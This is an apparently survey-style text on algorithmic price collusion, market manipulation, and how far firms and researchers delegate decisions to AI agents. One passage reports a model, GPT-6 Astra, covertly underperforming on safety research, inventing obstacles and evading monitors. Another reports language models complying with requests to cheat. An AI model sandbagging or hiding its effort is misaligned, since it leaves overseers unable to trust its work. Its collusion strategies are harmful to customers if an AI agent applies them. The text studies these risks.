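An example in which prices double illustrates the effect well but is a poor forecast of its size. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) fits an earlier model, in which sellers differ in speed but make no lasting commitment, to the prices and market shares of five online retailers. It estimates that the differences in speed raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%.

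### Programs that read each other's code

A program can also read another program's text. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how this can produce cooperation in a game played only once. In this section's first example, each firm would submit a program with the rule "charge the high price if the other program's text is identical to mine, and the low price otherwise". If both firms submit it, each earns 5. If one firm submits anything else, its rival charges the low price and it earns at most 3. Neither firm gains by deviating, even though there are no later rounds in which the other could punish it.

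The punishment is written into the code, and the rival can check it before the game begins, so the discount factor doesn't matter. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes this as a credible commitment that ordinary games do not allow. Tennenholtz also proved that many other outcomes can be equilibria, including any that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

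The matching rule breaks easily, since one extra space in one of the files would start a price war. To avoid this, *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but eventually a simulated copy cooperates without simulating anything, and the chain ends. If the probability is 5%, the chain has about 20 steps on average. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the method fails with three programs because each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

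Another solution is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this kind of reasoning by computer and then limited the information each program could get about the other. In their experiments, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation.

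Competing firms don't normally publish their pricing code, so full program equilibrium is an extreme case and partial knowledge is more realistic. Duclaux and colleagues mention agents whose only information about each other is that they share a base model. Two shops that rent the same language model are in this position, so each could learn something about the other's agent by questioning its own.

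### High prices without threats

In the models so far, when a firm undercuts its rivals, they cut their prices in return. Many economists regard the threat of such retaliation as part of the definition of collusion, and Q-learning programs have learned to make such threats in simulations. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that a regulator could not prevent collusion just by banning programs that retaliate.

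The first seller uses a no-regret learner, a program that over a long period earns on average almost as much as it would have earned by always charging the best single price, given what its rival charged. Many standard learning methods have this property, and it doesn't look suspicious. The second seller ignores the first and draws a price at random every day from a fixed range.

Suppose the second shop in the earlier shirt market picks its price at random between €10, the cost of a shirt, and €20, the most each of the 100 customers will pay, with every price equally likely. The learner could charge €11 and nearly always win the customers, but it would earn only about €90 a day. At €15 it wins on half the days and earns €250 a day on average, its highest possible average. The second shop wins on the other days, at an average price of €12.50, and averages €125 a day overall. Customers pay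 €13.75 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to €10.

The second shop can do better by choosing high prices more often. In the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, its best fixed mix of prices raises the average price about 74% of the way from cost to the monopoly price, or to roughly €17.40 for a shirt. The learner then earns almost the same profit at every price across a wide range, so it gains almost nothing by cutting its price. If the learner has a somewhat stronger version of the no-regret property, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to any other program.

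Prices end up high whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, although the proofs guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price. The model assumes that customers always buy from someone and that each seller can see the other's whole mix of prices. The result also requires that one seller not learn the way the other does. If both use common no-regret methods that respond to the rival's average past behaviour, prices fall to the competitive level.

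A test that removes the threat of retaliation and checks whether a high price survives would miss this case, because the case involves no such threat. It still counts as strategic exploitation because the second shop's profit depends on how the learner responds. The shop's random prices would earn it almost nothing against a rival that stayed near €10.

### Moving a price and selling to those who follow

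A trader can manipulate a market without a rival's cooperation, but she profits only if other people trade at the wrong price. Suppose each unit bought raises the price by 0.01 and each unit sold lowers it by the same amount. If she buys 100 units, the price climbs from 100 to 101, and she pays 100.50 on average, or 10,050 in total. When she sells them, the price falls back to 100 and she receives 10,050. She has earned nothing, and fees would leave her with a loss.

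If the market also includes trend-followers, who buy whatever has just gone up, they buy another 100 units after her purchase and lift the price to 102. She then sells as the price falls from 102 to 101, receives 10,150 and makes a profit of 100. The trend-followers paid 10,150 for units they could now sell for only 10,050, so her entire profit comes from them.

In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) studied the case without trend-followers. They showed that if a trade's impact on the price is permanent and doesn't vary over time, it must be proportional to the size of the trade, or a trader could profit on average by buying and selling back. Suppose 100 separate purchases of one unit raise the price by 0.03 each, from 100 to 103, but a single sale of 100 units lowers it by only 1. The trader pays about 10,150 and receives at least 10,200. She could repeat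 this for as long as the market reacted in the same way.

*Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) provides the theory for the case with trend-followers. In its model, well-informed speculators destabilize the market. On good news they buy more than the news justifies, because they expect the rise to attract trend-followers, and they later sell to those buyers at an inflated price. They don't need to lie or place fake orders to do this. Economists had often argued that such speculators steady a market, because they buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high.

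A trading program could look for such followers by making small test purchases. This would be easier if the followers were themselves programs with fixed rules, since those respond the same way every time.

### Newcomers, buyers and informed traders

High profits attract new sellers, and each newcomer makes undercutting more tempting for the others. If two shirt shops charge €20, each earns €500 a day. A shop that cuts its price to €19 earns €900 once and then almost nothing, so the €20 price lasts only if the discount factor is at least 0.44. With ten shops, each earns only €100 a day, and the threshold rises to 0.89. Rivals that respond slowly would fail to keep the price at €20, but programs that respond within a day could still do it. Entry can also eliminate the profit without lowering the price. If a shop costs €100 a day to run, entry stops at ten shops, and none of them makes a profit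 even though customers still pay €20.

More sellers do make it harder to settle on one price in the first place, especially if their programs differ. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites research by Keppo and colleagues in which larger and more varied groups of AI agents were less prone to collude, but adds that researchers have reached no overall consensus. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) similarly reports that two sellers using different learning programs rarely charged more than the competitive price in simulated markets.

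Buyers can defend themselves by placing larger, less frequent orders. In the first example, monthly reactions kept the price high because a cheat enjoyed only one month of extra sales. A large customer who orders a year's supply at once lets a cheat win the whole year's sales before rivals can respond. The discount factor is then 0.5 again, below the threshold of 0.6, and sellers can't sustain the high price. A marketplace can also help by steering customers towards cheaper sellers. Brown and MacKay cite work by Johnson and colleagues showing that such policies can increase competition even among programs that collude. They also find that a marketplace that cares mostly about its sellers' profits would rather give some of them faster programs.

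Informed traders limit manipulation. Suppose the price reaches 101, and traders who know the asset is worth 100 sell 100 units before the manipulator does. The price falls back to 100, she sells as it drops to 99, and she loses 100. In a fully efficient market, where prices already reflect all available information, past price rises would not help predict future prices, so traders would gain nothing by following a trend. Grossman and Stiglitz showed in 1980 that no market can be fully efficient if information is costly, because nobody would pay to collect information that prices already reflected. Some mispricing has to remain, but competition among informed traders keeps it small in busy markets.

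Efficient prices do not prevent collusion. Two shops can keep charging €20 for a shirt even if everyone knows that it costs €10 to supply.

### Too many possible outcomes

When reactions are fast, the theory of repeated games allows almost any price between the competitive level and the monopoly level. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose a complete pricing rule before play began and could not change it during the game. Any of the nine prices from 2, the competitive level, to 10 could be an equilibrium, so a regulator can't use the theory to predict which one will occur.

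Salcedo, and Lamba and Zhuk, narrow the range of possible outcomes with extra assumptions about how rarely owners revise their programs or how simply the programs respond. Researchers have to run actual learning programs to find out which outcomes they reach.

### Is collusion too hard to compute?

*Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (Maymin, 2026) makes a more ambitious argument, which would settle the matter with mathematics alone. It ties competition to the best-known open problem in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with their size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would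 give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

When a colluding firm's sales fall, it may not know whether a rival secretly cut its price or demand was weak. Maymin proves that telling these apart is NP-hard in general, by constructing markets in which the answer would also solve a well-known logic puzzle. If P equals NP, firms can detect and punish secret price cuts, and the high price holds under the same discount-factor condition as above. Maymin argues that if P does not equal NP, these cuts go unnoticed and prices fall to the competitive level. Since AI lets firms solve larger problems, it would push markets towards collusion.

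The argument fails because firms can detect cheating without solving the hard puzzle, which is to work out which state of demand explains the sales figures. Maymin assumes that every firm sees every price after each period, and in the market Maymin constructs for the proof, all the firms have agreed on a single price. A firm that sees a rival charge €19 instead of €20 therefore knows that the rival has cheated. Two firms with the profits in the first example can keep their high price at any discount factor above 0.6, whether or not P equals NP.

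Maymin tries to avoid this by letting the agreed price vary with demand, so that a cheat's price might look like the agreed price for a different level of demand. But no firm in the model observes demand before setting its price, so none could follow such an agreement. Even in Maymin's illustration, where the agreed prices are 7 and 4, the cheat charges 5.5, which matches neither. The illustration also contains an arithmetic error, since its demand formula gives a competitive price of about 7.3 when demand is high, above the 7 listed as the collusive price.

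The other half of the claim is also too strong. If P equaled NP, collusion would be possible, but firms that expected each other to compete would still compete. More computing power also can't recover information missing from the sales figures.

Even if firms could not see each other's prices, P ≠ NP would not be enough to protect customers. An NP-hard problem has some very hard cases, but the typical case may be easy. Maymin therefore also assumes that detection is practically impossible in the market under study, and argues, without fully proving it, that this holds for nearly all markets. Maymin also shows that firms can sustain partial collusion with a detector that is right more than half the time. A rough statistical test might be that accurate even if the exact problem is intractable.

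Better software would probably help colluding firms detect secret price-cutting, which the economist George Stigler called the chief difficulty of collusion in 1964. When sellers negotiate discounts in private, a firm has to infer cheating from its own sales. How much software improves that inference depends on the data and the method, not on whether P equals NP.

Maymin also cites Borgs and colleagues, who proved in 2010 that finding an equilibrium of a repeated game with three players can be intractable. That result covers games with arbitrary payoffs, which may have no simple strategy available. Shops that sell the same shirt have an easier problem, because "charge €20 until somebody charges less" takes only a few lines of code.

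## Surveys and experiments on how much authority people hand over

Before a program can collude or move a market, someone has to let it set prices or place orders. Researchers can use theory to work out when an owner should do that, but they need surveys, usage records and experiments to find out how often people do. The most careful figures come from British finance, where regulators have surveyed firms repeatedly and define autonomy explicitly.

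### AI agents in British finance

The newest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), is a joint project with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about AI agents. Among those 105, 80% already used agents and another 14% planned to start within a year. They gave their agents very different amounts of freedom:

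| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms | Number of firms (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within rules set in advance | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, except that certain actions need a person's approval ("conditional autonomy") | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time ("broad autonomy") | 2% | 2 |

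The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can run a restricted agent in one department and a freer one in another. Firms were most cautious with money. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year. 16% already used agents to write to customers automatically, and 34% either did so or planned to.

Large trading firms seem equally cautious. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026).

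The 2% figure represents only about two firms, so two more would have doubled it. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not about the whole industry. Firms also have some reason to sound careful when answering their own regulator.

A bigger problem is that the figures count firms rather than decisions. A single broadly autonomous agent at a large bank could make more decisions in a day than all the less autonomous agents at fifty small insurers. The 9% figure also doesn't mean that people place the remaining trades by hand. Banks have long used programs that split a large order into pieces and send them to an exchange without a trader approving each one. A firm that has run such a program for twenty years may not think of it as an AI agent.

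*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of 118 firms, found that only 2% of AI use cases were fully autonomous. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2% in the results above, because the survey counted use cases, the separate purposes for which a firm uses AI. Some automated decision-making took place in 55% of use cases. Of those, 24% (about 13% of all use cases) were semi-autonomous, meaning the AI made a range of decisions alone but people were supposed to oversee critical or ambiguous ones.

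The 2024 survey and the 2026 figures can't show whether autonomy has grown or shrunk, because the first measures the share of use cases that are autonomous and the second measures the share of firms with any autonomous AI. If 100 firms each used AI for 50 purposes and let it decide alone in one of them, the 2024 method would give 2% and the 2026 method would give 100%. The 2024 survey also covered every kind of AI, including simple scoring models, while the 2026 figures cover agents.

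The 2026 survey suggests that some control has gone to suppliers. Outside companies provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own safety assurances. A bank's staff can make every final decision and still know little about how a system produced its advice.

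### Why other surveys give higher figures

Other surveys make delegation look far more common. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms in the report, compared with the 2% in Britain that had broadly autonomous agents. The gap is more likely to come from different meanings of "autonomy" than from British firms being that much more cautious. An agent that files documents by itself under fixed rules is autonomous in the ordinary sense, but it would fall in the second row of the British table.

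Surveys of other industries have the same problem. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics. Of these, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% said they could monitor, detect and recover from problems across most or all of their agents. In another survey, described in Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. This may mean that the software has the feature, whether or not anyone has switched it on.

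Some questions also mix what firms do with what they intend to do. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on firms that let agents change live computer systems based on automated tests, with no human review. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose firms used autonomous agents said they already allowed this for some changes or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Plumb attributes the drop to growing hesitancy, which may be right, but few companies rebuild their approval procedures in a month. Part of the change probably comes from different people answering, or from plans that are easy to revise.

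The largest international survey of finance, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covers 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. It found that firms use AI mostly for internal work. Four of the five most common uses were back-office functions, and 79% of firms were at least piloting the most common use, automating internal processes. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents, while about 21% had gone beyond a pilot. Burges Salmon thinks these are mostly young technology firms using specialised products for well-defined, repeatable tasks.

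The Cambridge respondents may have overstated how mature their use of AI is. More than half of the industry respondents spent under $100,000 a year on AI, yet they reported high maturity in generative AI and agents. That could be accurate for a small firm renting a good product, but some firms may call their use mature once staff have chatbot accounts.

In a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*), use of agents had risen sharply over the past year, but most organisations still limited what agents could do alone. Eighty-two percent of respondents worried about accuracy and security.

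Members of the public mostly want the final say over what AI agents do for them. InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 British adults by the polling company Censuswide. The most popular way of using an agent, chosen by 27%, was to have it prepare an action and wait for approval. Another 23% would let it do routine tasks but wanted to authorise the important steps, and 34% would hand over no control at all, rising to 47% among people over 55. These answers describe an imagined product, and people may feel differently once a real one has saved them time.

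### What users do once an agent is running

Usage records avoid some of these problems because they show what people did with a working agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic analysed sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code, which normally asks before it edits a file or runs a command. Users can instead tell it to approve its own actions. New users did this for all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%.

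Those experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they were still paying attention. Many had stopped approving steps in advance and instead watched the work and stepped in when it went wrong, an arrangement Aghion and Tirole called contingent delegation. It works if the user notices a mistake in time and can undo it, which is usually possible with code but not with a completed trade.

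Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of these actions, and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions from limited information, so the 73% includes cases where it could tell only that someone appeared to be involved.

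Most of this activity was software work, in which a user can run a test and see whether the program works. Pricing and trading decisions are rarely so easy to check. If a shop earns less after a price change, its owner doesn't know what she would have earned at the old price. The records show that people delegate more as they gain experience with a tool whose output they can inspect, but they are weaker evidence about how people delegate decisions they can't inspect.

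### Handing over AI research

AI companies have gone further than most firms in delegating their own work, and that work includes designing the next generation of AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how far the company's coding agents have taken over research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person, then estimated how many the agents finished without human help:

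| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

The October success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users among the researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on agents, while OpenAI maintained that humans were still central to the research.

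That may well be true even though the success rates doubled. Suppose a project consists of five independent tasks of two to four hours, each with a 46% chance of success. An agent would finish the whole project unaided about 2% of the time, so a researcher would nearly always have to step in. With the success rate from March, the same calculation gives 0.06%. Moderate gains on single tasks can produce very large gains on long projects, and at higher success rates a person would soon have little reason to step in.

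Finishing a task is also different from deciding which task to do. A researcher who has an agent run forty experiments keeps real authority over the project if she chose the experiments and reads the results closely. If she asks the agent for promising ideas and approves the first three, she has handed over much more, even though the agent's completion rate could be the same in both cases.

The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how this delegation affected the pace of AI R&D in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. The main result, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a combined index of benchmarks since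 October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, the pace without AI's contribution would have been only about 1.2 times the old one.

Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, but still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

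The assessment shows that delegation is beneficial, which gives AI companies a strong reason to delegate more. It doesn't measure who decides what to build, but if laboratories competing with each other can double their pace by checking less, they face the same pressure as a trader whose competitors act in milliseconds.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI described a risk of delegating this work. Staff had noticed its GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks with two descriptions. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as making AI more capable, and about 10% when they were described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

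The model did not say it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. The drop coincided with signs of ethical doubt in the model, and some of the tasks were uncomfortable, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI concluded that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. It did not find the exact cause, though the gap had grown during reinforcement learning.

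GPT-6 Astra's effort varied with the stated purpose of the work, as an employee's might but a simple pricing program's would not. Its users chose the task and could reject the output, but they couldn't easily tell whether a poor result came from a hard problem or from low effort. A firm that relies on such an agent for a price or a forecast would have the same trouble.

### A small say is often enough

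Many people prefer to keep control of a decision even when it costs them money. In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler let participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. Participants gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that participants who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often refused to rely on it afterwards, even when they had seen it outperform a human. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The results probably differ because only the participants in the first study had seen the program make mistakes.

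Dietvorst and colleagues then found an easy way to reduce the aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), participants forecast students' test scores and could earn money for accuracy. When using the program meant accepting its forecasts unchanged, about a third chose to use it. When they could adjust each of its forecasts by a few points, about three quarters chose to use it. In further experiments, people cared very little about how large an adjustment they could make.

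This is good news for firms, since the program was more accurate than most participants and a harmless concession persuaded them to use it. It also means that a token right to intervene can persuade people to give up most of their control. For example, a merchant who can change a recommended price by up to 2% may feel that she is setting it herself.

### Giving a program a goal and letting it cheat

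People may also delegate because they want something done that they would rather not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, through experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, a participant sees a die roll and reports the result. Higher reports pay more, so someone who rolls a 2 can earn extra money by lying and reporting a 6.

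Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had to instruct a program to do it. The researchers varied how the instructions worked:

| Who reports, and how the participant gives instructions | Participants who stayed honest (approx.) |
|---|---|
| The participant reports the roll | 95% |
| A program follows explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6" | 75% |
| A program learns from example data that the participant selects | 50% |
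| A program pursues a goal that the participant sets on a scale from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

Participants were more likely to ask for a lie the less exactly they had to spell it out. To cheat using explicit rules, they had to write down a false number. When setting a goal, they only had to turn a dial towards profit, and could tell themselves that they never asked the program to cheat. Choosing example data fell in between, because they picked dishonest examples but wrote no rule. The pattern also held when participants were free to do the task themselves.

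In later experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers gave these to either human agents or large language models such as GPT-4. Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people. When an instruction called for full cheating, the models usually complied, but most human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced the cheating. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting in that particular task, while general reminders to behave ethically worked less well.

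A die-roll game is very different from a price-fixing case. The sums were small, cheating took money only from a research budget, and there was no legal oversight. The researchers also tested models that are now well out of date, so the compliance rates may not apply to current ones. The result about interfaces is more likely to hold for current models because it concerns people's behavior. However, participants may have taken a dial that runs from accuracy to profit as an invitation to choose profit, and some may not have thought through what the program would do at that setting.

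The finding remains relevant to business even if that last possibility is correct. An owner who tells an agent to maximise this quarter's profit is using the fourth interface. She may suspect that the agent could copy a rival's prices or mislead customers, or she may never consider it, and neither she nor a court could easily prove which. On this evidence, strategic exploitation can happen even if the program has no bad intentions and the owner never asks for it outright. A vague instruction may be enough if the program interprets it in the profitable way.

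### When people stop checking

Most firms in the British survey rely on a person to make the final decision or approve certain actions, which protects them only if the person catches the program's mistakes. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated aid when other available information shows it is wrong.

In an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had only the gauges, and others also had an aid that announced important events. The aid was usually right but occasionally missed an event. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it, although both groups had the same gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation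 about two times in three.

Experience makes doctors less likely to be misled by a program's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced doctors were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

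If the AI were right in 90% of cases as hard as these, an inexperienced doctor using its advice would be right in 74%, because she sometimes rejects good advice and usually accepts bad advice. Even the most experienced doctors would be right in only about 79%. Giving a person the final say can therefore make decisions worse while making everyone feel safer.

A better program can make people less careful. Athey and colleagues predicted that people with a good AI to fall back on might stop paying attention. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters judged job applications with help from an AI of higher or lower quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. This supports Athey and colleagues' advice that a firm may gain from an AI unreliable enough to keep its staff alert. But this was one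 experiment on one kind of task, and a firm would need to be very sure of the effect before deliberately buying worse software.

### Managers who reject price advice

Managers who set prices for a living defer to software less than the students did. Zara's managers often overruled theirs, but their acceptance rates don't show whether the overrides were improvements.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer where software recommended which products to stock and merchants could overrule it. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing, for which the software had little history to learn from, but lowered it for mature and declining products. It would therefore be sensible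 to let merchants decide on new products and leave older ones to the software.

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2024) studies hotels whose managers receive price recommendations from software and decide whether to act on them. Changing a price takes effort, so managers ignore recommendations that would make little difference. In the paper's model, the software can therefore bring prices closer to the best ones by distorting its advice. Suppose the best price for a room rises from €100 to €104, but the manager acts only on changes of €5 or more. If the software recommends €104, the manager ignores it and the price stays at €100. If it recommends €105, the manager accepts, and the price is €1 from the best one instead of €4.

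The researchers estimate that hotels lose money through this distortion and could gain by automating prices completely. Automation removes the effort of changing a price, so the software no longer needs to exaggerate. Hotels therefore have a motive to take the manager out of the decision even if her judgement is as good as the program's. The example also shows that override rates can overstate a manager's control. A manager who rejects half of the recommendations looks independent, but the software may already have adjusted its advice to what she tends to accept.

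### Approval that has become a formality

The surveys' greatest weakness is that they record the procedure a firm has adopted, not what its employees do with it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who reviews a shortlist prepared by AI. He still chooses whom to hire, but the software has already ranked the candidates and left some off the shortlist. In the British survey, this recruiter's firm could truthfully say that its agents only support human decisions, the lowest of the four levels.

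Workload can have the same effect. An employee who must approve 600 actions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, without breaks. Her firm has conditional autonomy on paper, but if an action takes five minutes to check properly, the agent holds the real authority over most of the actions. Written rules are a poor guide to how closely firms monitor their AI systems. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the British survey had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

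Employees may also misjudge how much the software does for them. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but METR's timings showed they had been 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey on model use that Anthropic had cited in a risk report, because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them, and METR's own earlier research on such surveys.

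Companies can also misjudge their own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the company's August 2026 report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. However, the review found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Even accurate logs of approvals are hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of the actions for which the agent asks permission. Suppose the agent is wrong in 7 of every 100 requests. A careful user who rejects exactly those 7 has the same 93% approval rate as a bored user who rejects 7 at random and, on average, approves six and a half of the wrong ones. A firm could tell the two apart by adding a few deliberately wrong requests and counting how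 many each user rejects.

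## Simulated product markets with learning algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment on the prices that competing learning programs reach. They put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market, gave them no information about the market and no way to communicate, and rewarded each only for its own profit. The programs nearly always ended up charging well above the competitive price.

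### The market and the programs

Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply. In every period both set a price at the same moment, and customers then buy from seller 1, buy from seller 2, or buy nothing. The share of customers who choose seller 1 is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 2 stands for the quality of the products and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to customers, who switch sellers more readily if it is smaller.

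If each seller maximises its own profit given the other's price, both charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93 and earn 0.338 on each. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% at the competitive price to 27% at the monopoly price.

The programs choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They remember only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Each program therefore keeps a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 values, one for every price in every situation. After each period it updates a single value:

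new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the program chose, and Q(s, a) is its estimate of all present and future profit from choosing that price. The program has just earned profit π and now faces situation s′, for which the highest value in the table is max Q(s′, a′). The discount factor, δ, is 0.95. The learning rate, α, is between 0 and 1 and sets how far one result moves the estimate.

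Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period. The program's table values charging 1.78 again at 6.46, which is what a profit of 0.323 in every period is worth. It values undercutting at 1.58 slightly higher, at 6.50, so the program undercuts and earns 0.35. But the best value in the new situation is only 6.00, because the rival tends to respond with a low price. If α is 0.15, the new value of undercutting is

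0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.43.

This is below 6.46, so the program has learned not to undercut and will keep its price unchanged the next time both prices are 1.78.

A program that always chose the price with the highest estimated value would never test its estimates for the other prices. The researchers therefore made it choose at random with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. In their main example β is 0.000004, so the program still picks 67% of its prices at random after 100,000 periods, but fewer than 2% after a million. They ran 1,000 markets for each combination of 100 values of α and 100 values of β.

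### High profits and what happens to a cheat

To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The measure is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. If both sellers charge 1.78, it is (0.323 − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223), or 0.87.

The researchers measured profits once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. Nearly all the markets reached this point, taking from 400,000 to several million periods. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on α and β.

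High profits alone don't prove collusion, since a program may charge a high price only because it has not learned that a lower one would earn more. So the researchers forced one program to undercut for a single period to see how the other would respond. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

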